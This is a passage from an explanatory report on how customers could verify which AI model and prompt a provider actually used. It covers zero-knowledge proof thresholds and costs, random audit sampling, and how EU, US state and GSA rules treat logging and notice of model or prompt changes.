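Both thresholds default to a loose 0.5. Song states that a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. The argument for this choice is that real cheating usually affects nearly everything. If a router sends the request to a cheaper model, every step is wrong. Quantizing the weights makes at least 68% of the computation fail by Song's strictest count, and all of it if the count includes later steps that depend on the failed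 ones. A provider that mixed two models within one answer would have to keep both loaded and would save at most half the cost.

FlashProve-Next applies the threshold σ separately to reading the input and writing the answer, because a single threshold for the whole request would leave a loophole. If a user sends a 10,000-token document and gets a 500-token answer, writing the answer is only about 5% of the computation, so a provider could write the whole answer with a cheaper model and stay far below the threshold.

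The proof examines random samples from three pools: the computation for reading, the computation for writing, and the tokens. If half of a pool is bad, k samples all miss the bad half with probability 0.5ᵏ. The provider's own software derives the samples from a hash of the finished record, so a cheat could keep changing the record and trying again until it got lucky. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, which is more than 18 billion billion. With 105 samples per pool, or 315 in all, the chance of success over all those attempts is

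2⁶⁴ × 0.5¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹

or about 1 in 2 trillion. Other possible failures of the cryptography bring the total allowance to about 1 in a trillion. A threshold of 0.1 needs 2,073 samples and makes the proof about 6.6 times as expensive. The provider can use only 153 samples if the customer supplies the random choice after receiving a commitment to the answer, because the provider can't then retry in private.

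### What the proof hides

The proof conceals the weights, the hidden prompts and the hidden reasoning. The design is also meant to hide the depth, width and number formats, but the current version reveals the model's rough dimensions. An outsider can still see what the API reveals, such as the number of reasoning tokens.

Failed proofs can also leak secrets. If a rounding error occasionally made an honest answer impossible to prove, the failure would depend on the hidden calculation. Song shows that a failure rate of one in a million would give an attacker useful information after about a million requests. The tolerance therefore has to be wide enough to accept every honest answer. In tests on five models, it accepted all of about 3.8 million honest calculations.

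Those tests depended on the right settings. With the default setting of PyTorch, a common program for running models, about three-quarters of the rows checked in certain steps of one small model fell outside the tolerance, by up to 31 times. An honest company using the default could have failed its own proofs. Changing the setting and the precision of the final step slowed the server by 1% to 3%.

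The commitment covers hidden prompts. If xAI had been using such proofs when someone edited Grok's prompt in May 2025, the company would have had to publish a new model_id or stop producing valid proofs. Users would have seen that something had changed that night, but not what the new instructions said. They also could not have told whether the prompt or the weights had changed unless xAI explained it.

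Song lists several kinds of cheating that the system doesn't cover. A provider can run the full computation and still change a small share of the tokens. With very long inputs, it can skip parts of the text that the model hardly uses, and the effect is too small to distinguish from rounding. In a test with 32,000 tokens, a provider that knew exactly which parts to skip could have avoided between a third and a half of the computation, depending on how much the proof system recorded. The first version also excludes customers who set their own temperature.

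### What FlashProve-Next costs

Song proved complete answers from Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with about 600 million weights, treating it as if it were closed.

| | Earlier version, 315 samples | Newer version, 153 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics card | Consumer | Workstation |
| Time to make the proof | 3,878 seconds | 570 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 150 MB | 8 MB |
| Time to check it | 12 seconds | 11 seconds |

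The provider must also prove once that its commitment is well formed, which took about an hour for this model. The newer version looks much faster, but part of the improvement comes from using a different card and fewer samples.

Writing the answer took 5.5 seconds, so proving it took about 100 times as long. Song suggests that a provider could prove a random 1% of its answers, which would roughly double its computing bill. That estimate is too favourable, because the 5.5 seconds is for a server handling one request at a time. On Song's smaller card, handling 32 requests together raised output from 356 to 8,468 tokens per second. If a busy server is 24 times as efficient, a proof takes about 2,400 times as much server time as the answer, and proving 1% of answers takes about 24 times as much as serving all of them. To spend only as much server time on proofs as on answers, the provider could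 prove only about one answer in 2,400.

Commercial models are also much larger than Qwen3-0.6B. Song's test on a model with 4 billion weights took 273 seconds but used only six samples, four of them for the computation. A provider that got half of the computation wrong would have a 1 in 16 chance of passing those four. The test shows that the software can handle the larger model, but it isn't a usable security check. FlashProve, an earlier system from a different team, has proved answers from a model with 400 billion weights. Proving took about 72 times as long as the model takes to read the same text, but the proof covers a whole-number copy of the model.

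### How many answers to check

Proving every answer is too expensive, but an auditor can learn a lot from a few answers chosen at random. If a provider swaps a share p of its answers and every check is reliable, the chance that n checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of answers are swapped, an auditor who checks 60 answers has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one swapped answer. If 0.1% are swapped, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. For small shares, dividing 3 by the share gives a good estimate of the number of checks needed.

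| Share of answers swapped | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

An auditor needs about 3,000 checks to detect a swap affecting 0.1% of answers, whether the provider sends a million answers a day or a billion. The checks have to be a random sample of real traffic, since a provider may swap models only at certain times.

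Imperfect checks change these figures a good deal. If a check detects only 60% of the swapped answers, the auditor needs 99 checks instead of 59 to catch a 5% swap. False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose 0.1% of answers are swapped and the check wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Out of 3,000 checks, the auditor will get about 3 real catches and 30 false alarms. Each flagged answer then needs a second, stronger test. A zero-knowledge proof would suit this well, since the provider would have to make only about 33.

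Random checks can also discourage cheating. Prime Intellect, the company where most of TOPLOC's designers worked, used the method to train a model on computers that it didn't control. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how contributors ran the model and sent fingerprints with their results. Prime Intellect could check a batch up to 100 times faster than a contributor could produce it, and could save more time by checking only a random selection. It rewarded valid work and penalised invalid work, and contributors didn't know which batches it would check. The penalty in such a scheme has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. If a contributor saves one cent by faking a batch and the company checks one batch in 100, the penalty has to be more than a dollar.

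This arithmetic measures a provider's general conduct and is of little use for judging any single answer. Suppose a patient wants to know whether the advertised model wrote one piece of medical advice. An audit that found no swaps in 3,000 answers makes this likely, but proving it requires evidence about that answer. A provider could save the record of every calculation in case someone complains, but the records would be large. Song's earlier version recorded 0.82 MB per token even for the tiny model, or about 820 MB for a 1,000-token answer.

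### Are the committed weights the advertised weights?

A proof ties an answer to the weights behind a commitment, but someone still has to show that those are the weights the company advertised. Anyone can check this for an open model by calculating the commitment from the published files, but for a closed model the company makes the commitment itself. It could commit to a cheaper model, call it by the name of the expensive one, and produce valid proofs for every answer. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a valid proof against private weights doesn't guarantee that the provider ran a model as large as the one it advertised.

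An independent tester could close much of this gap. A body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could run its usual tests through the API, demand proofs for a random sample of the answers, and publish the scores next to the model_id. A customer whose own proofs showed the same model_id would know that the tested model had produced their answers. The tester wouldn't need to see the weights file or watch anyone hash it, as it would if it were publishing a hash of the file. The scores would also directly measure how well the model works, which is what customers care about, rather than how many weights it has.

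### What runs today

Prime Intellect used TOPLOC in a training run with contributors' computers, not in a service that sells answers to the public. Anyone can use DiFR's published code to spot-check a host of an open-weight model at temperature zero. Checking ordinary traffic requires hosts to share their seeds and use a known method of picking tokens. vLLM, a widely used serving program, already lets customers set a seed, so the main question is whether hosts will offer this.

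TensorCommitments is open-source research code. FlashProve-Next is a working prototype by one independent researcher, who has tested it with vLLM. Song checked much of the mathematics by computer, but not whether the software that makes the proofs matches its mathematical model. Zhou and colleagues found no test of zkLLM or TOPLOC on a commercial service. By contrast, Apple already uses hardware attestation to protect requests from its customers' phones.

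According to *NanoZK*, only contracts currently deter a provider from swapping models. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found none that requires a provider to let customers verify which model handled their request.

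## What the law makes developers record and report

Several laws make companies keep logs, publish reports or warn buyers about changes, but none lets customers check which model answered them. Most of these duties cover narrower uses or more serious events than those in the disputes over Claude Code, Grok and ChatGPT.

### Logs for high-risk systems in Europe

The European Union's AI Act reserves its strictest rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including software used in hiring, education and migration. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help identify situations where the system may become a risk or undergo a "substantial modification". They must also support monitoring by the provider, which makes the system, and the deployer,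 which uses it.

Under Article 3, a change made after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and the change either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or alters the system's purpose. The provider must then assess the system again.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. If it replaces the model with a newer version, as its assessment said it would, and the rankings stay accurate, that is probably not a substantial modification. Then an engineer adds one line to the system prompt telling the software to mark down career breaks, and many mothers drop to the bottom of the list. This change probably is a substantial modification, although the weights haven't changed.

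Article 12 leaves much of the log's content to the provider. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, lists inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors as the typical contents of current logs. The paper argues that such logs miss failures in how people and the system divide the work. For someone alleging a secret change, the model version is the most useful item in the log, but a log without the hidden instructions would not be enough to explain the applicants' rankings.

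Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Flux Point Studios, which sells record-keeping technology, warns deployers against relying on a software vendor to keep the logs, because the system may still be in use after the vendor's contract ends.

The EU's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products that already have their own safety rules. Under Article 111, most systems already on the market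 by then stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly, which gives companies with older systems a reason to call their changes minor.

Most general chatbots are not high-risk. Their makers have to let people know that they are talking to an AI, but they don't have to name the model. The amendments did not postpone the disclosure duty, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's regulator.

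Companies that make general-purpose models have further duties under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation of the model's training and testing up to date, give it to the EU's AI Office on request, and supply information to businesses that build on the model. They must also publish a summary of the training data. If a company retrains a model, the change should therefore appear in documents that a regulator can demand. A new system prompt for a chatbot that uses the same weights may not appear there, because the documentation describes the model and not every product that uses it.

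### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states regulate developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as following one template. They mainly address catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause mass deaths. The strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

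| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Public report on a new or substantially modified model | By the time it goes into use | By the time it goes into use | By the time it goes into use |
| Report of a critical safety incident to the state | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

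Developers have to disclose a change in a public report only if it makes the model "substantially modified". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the Illinois law doesn't define "substantially". Even a required report wouldn't settle many disputes, because it must include the release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions, but not a hash, system prompt or list of what changed. Large developers must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risk.

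The incidents that developers must report are much worse than a chatbot getting lazy. California's definition includes unauthorised modification of a model's weights, but only if it leads to death or injury. The unauthorised edit that made Grok talk about South Africa would not have qualified, because xAI said the edit was to the prompt, not the weights, and nobody reported an injury. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that Illinois gives developers 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

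Each large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework required in Illinois must describe how the company protects unreleased weights against unauthorised modification. This requirement covers tampering by a rogue engineer, but not a change that the company's managers approved, which is what users usually suspect.

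The Illinois audit is the only one of these duties that requires an outsider to examine the company. According to Cooley, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, examines its internal controls and identifies material deviations. If a company's framework required two people to approve any change to a safeguard, an auditor could discover a change that one person had made alone. But an auditor would have little reason to look into a weaker default setting in a coding tool, because that has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

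### What federal agencies now demand

A new clause in federal purchasing contracts creates a more direct duty to announce changes. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, put the clause into effect on October 19, 2026. It is separate from the supply-chain laws that the Pentagon used against Anthropic. The clause applies when an agency buys a system in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley, lists chatbots and agents among the systems the clause covers.

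Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) gives most of the deadlines, and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* adds the deadline for changes that make a model worse.

| What happens | When the contractor must tell the agency |
|---|---|
| A material change, such as adding or replacing a model | 30 calendar days in advance |
| A material change that noticeably increases bias, weakens safeguards, or harms performance or truthfulness | Within 7 calendar days |
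| The model's maker announces its retirement | Within 5 business days of the maker's notice |
| A material violation of the clause | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| A security incident affecting government data | Within 72 hours, then daily |

The contractor often doesn't make the model. For example, a contractor selling an agency a tool built on Claude Code in March 2026 could not have reported the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, because Anthropic hadn't found it yet. The contractor would have learned the cause from Anthropic's postmortem on April 23, four weeks after the bug shipped. Legal 500 advises contractors to write the same notice duties into their supplier agreements.

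The rules on fallbacks are less clear. GSA's first public draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required a system to show "model routing decisions with accompanying rationale", which is what the GPT-4o subscribers wanted. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the final version requires a summary of the recorded steps when a system uses reasoning, retrieval or agents, which the agency can get through the user interface and an audit trail. The article doesn't mention routing. A contractor that added a new fallback model would probably have to give 30 days' notice, but might not have to say which answers came from that model.

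The first draft counted metadata and logs as government data, which the government owns. The final clause excludes them, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). In a dispute, the agency would own the model's answers, but the contractor would own much of the evidence about what produced them. The agency does have one strong tool, the right to run automated tests on the model whenever it likes. It can also suspend use at any time.

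In June GSA had asked for comments on a danger similar to the Pentagon's, this time from foreign control of models, that "changes to the LLM could covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions". But the June draft also excused contractors from disclosing weights, source code or trade secrets, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) points out. An agency that relied only on the notices would have to take the contractor's word for what had changed.

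### A prompt edited on Monday

On Monday, December 7, 2026, a company adds a line to its chatbot's system prompt telling it to keep answers short. On Tuesday, users complain that the chatbot has become careless.

If the chatbot serves the general public, the company probably doesn't have to tell anyone about the change. The EU's logging rules don't cover such a chatbot. In the United States, a one-line prompt change about length is unlikely to count as a substantial modification of a frontier model, and careless answers are not a critical safety incident. No rule described here requires the company to keep the old prompt. If someone sued, a court could order the company to hand over whatever records survive, as happened with ChatGPT's logs.

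Suppose a US agency bought the chatbot under the GSA clause. If the edit counts as a material change, the contractor should have given notice by November 7. The contractor may reply that a line about length isn't material. That defence is weaker if the answers got worse, because the contractor must then tell the agency within seven days. The first draft counted those days from when the contractor identified the problem. Under that draft, a contractor that confirmed the complaints on Tuesday would have until December 15.

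Suppose the same edit happens a year later, on Monday, December 6, 2027, when employers in the EU use the chatbot to screen job applicants. The high-risk rules will have applied for four days, so a newly released system must produce logs. The provider and the employers each keep the logs they control, and national authorities can ask to see them. An employer that has reason to think the system has become a risk must tell the provider and the authority. Rejected applicants get no notice of the edit. An applicant who sues in July 2028 may also find that the logs from that Monday are gone, because the six-month minimum for keeping them ended in June.

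| Who uses the chatbot | Who must hold a record of the edit | Who may see it | Who must hear about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Probably nobody | A court, if someone sues | Nobody |
| A US agency | The contractor, to the extent its audit trail covers the edit | The agency | The contracting officer, if the change is material |
| Employers in the EU, from December 2027 | The provider and the employers, if the logs capture it | National authorities | The provider and the authority, if an employer suspects a risk |

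### Should companies have to announce changes?

A general duty to give notice of changes would help the customers and researchers whom a hidden switch can mislead. Laws against deceptive advertising may apply to a company that sells one model under another's name, but an unannounced prompt edit often breaks no promise by the company. Auditors also need notice, because an Illinois auditor who examines a system in March can't vouch for it in September without knowing what the company changed in between.

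The strongest objection is that there would be too many reports. GSA's June draft counted any modification as material if it "could affect" the trustworthiness, security or operational integrity of a contract. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small technology firms, answered that any software change could do that. Engineers and automated tools make hundreds or thousands of changes a day, and the official who received the reports wouldn't know the system well enough to pick out the dangerous ones. At one minute each, 1,000 reports would take nearly 17 hours to read. Alston & Bird (2026) reported that companies at a GSA hearing in July also called the 30-day and seven-day deadlines commercially impracticable.

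The association proposed that contractors assess the risk of each change themselves and report only those "likely" to do harm. This would reduce the number of reports, but the standard fails for the changes that caused trouble. Anthropic's tests suggested that its lower effort setting and its 25-word limit would do little or no harm, so an honest company could have reported neither under it.

The association also pointed out that faults can lie dormant. In 2021 a bug at the internet company Fastly went unnoticed from mid-May until early June, when it caused a mass outage. A notice therefore may not reveal a fault on the day it ships, which is a good reason to keep a record of every change. Investigators will need to go back weeks or months to find the one that mattered. The cost objection is much weaker against a record than against a notice. Engineers already track edits to their code with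 programs such as git and could track prompts and default settings the same way, and nobody would have to read the entries until something went wrong.

Even a single notice can go unread, as Claude Code's pop-up about effort apparently did for many users. A label on the answer itself, like the one Anthropic now shows when Opus replaces Fable, reaches people when it matters to them.

Companies have fair reason to keep prompts secret, since competitors could copy them and abusers could study them. A company could instead publish a dated cryptographic commitment to each prompt and reveal the text later or only to an auditor. On Tuesday, the users in the example would know that the prompt had changed on Monday, but not how. This would give an abuser very little information, but it would not resolve Anthropic's original worry about Fable 5, because anyone probing for a new hidden safeguard would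 learn roughly when to look. For safeguards against serious misuse, a regulator could allow the company to delay publication and give the record to an auditor in the meantime.

Even a prompt and accurate notice is of limited use to customers who can't test the new version before losing the old one. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Law Zava, 2026) advises private buyers to follow GSA in combining notice with access to the replacement model and tests that the buyer runs. GSA's first draft asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to keep both models available for at least 30 days before a major replacement and 15 days before a minor one. The final clause requires contractors to make their best efforts to provide access to the successor when a model's maker retires it. A large agency can bargain for such terms, but a subscriber paying $20 a month has to accept whatever the company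 offers.
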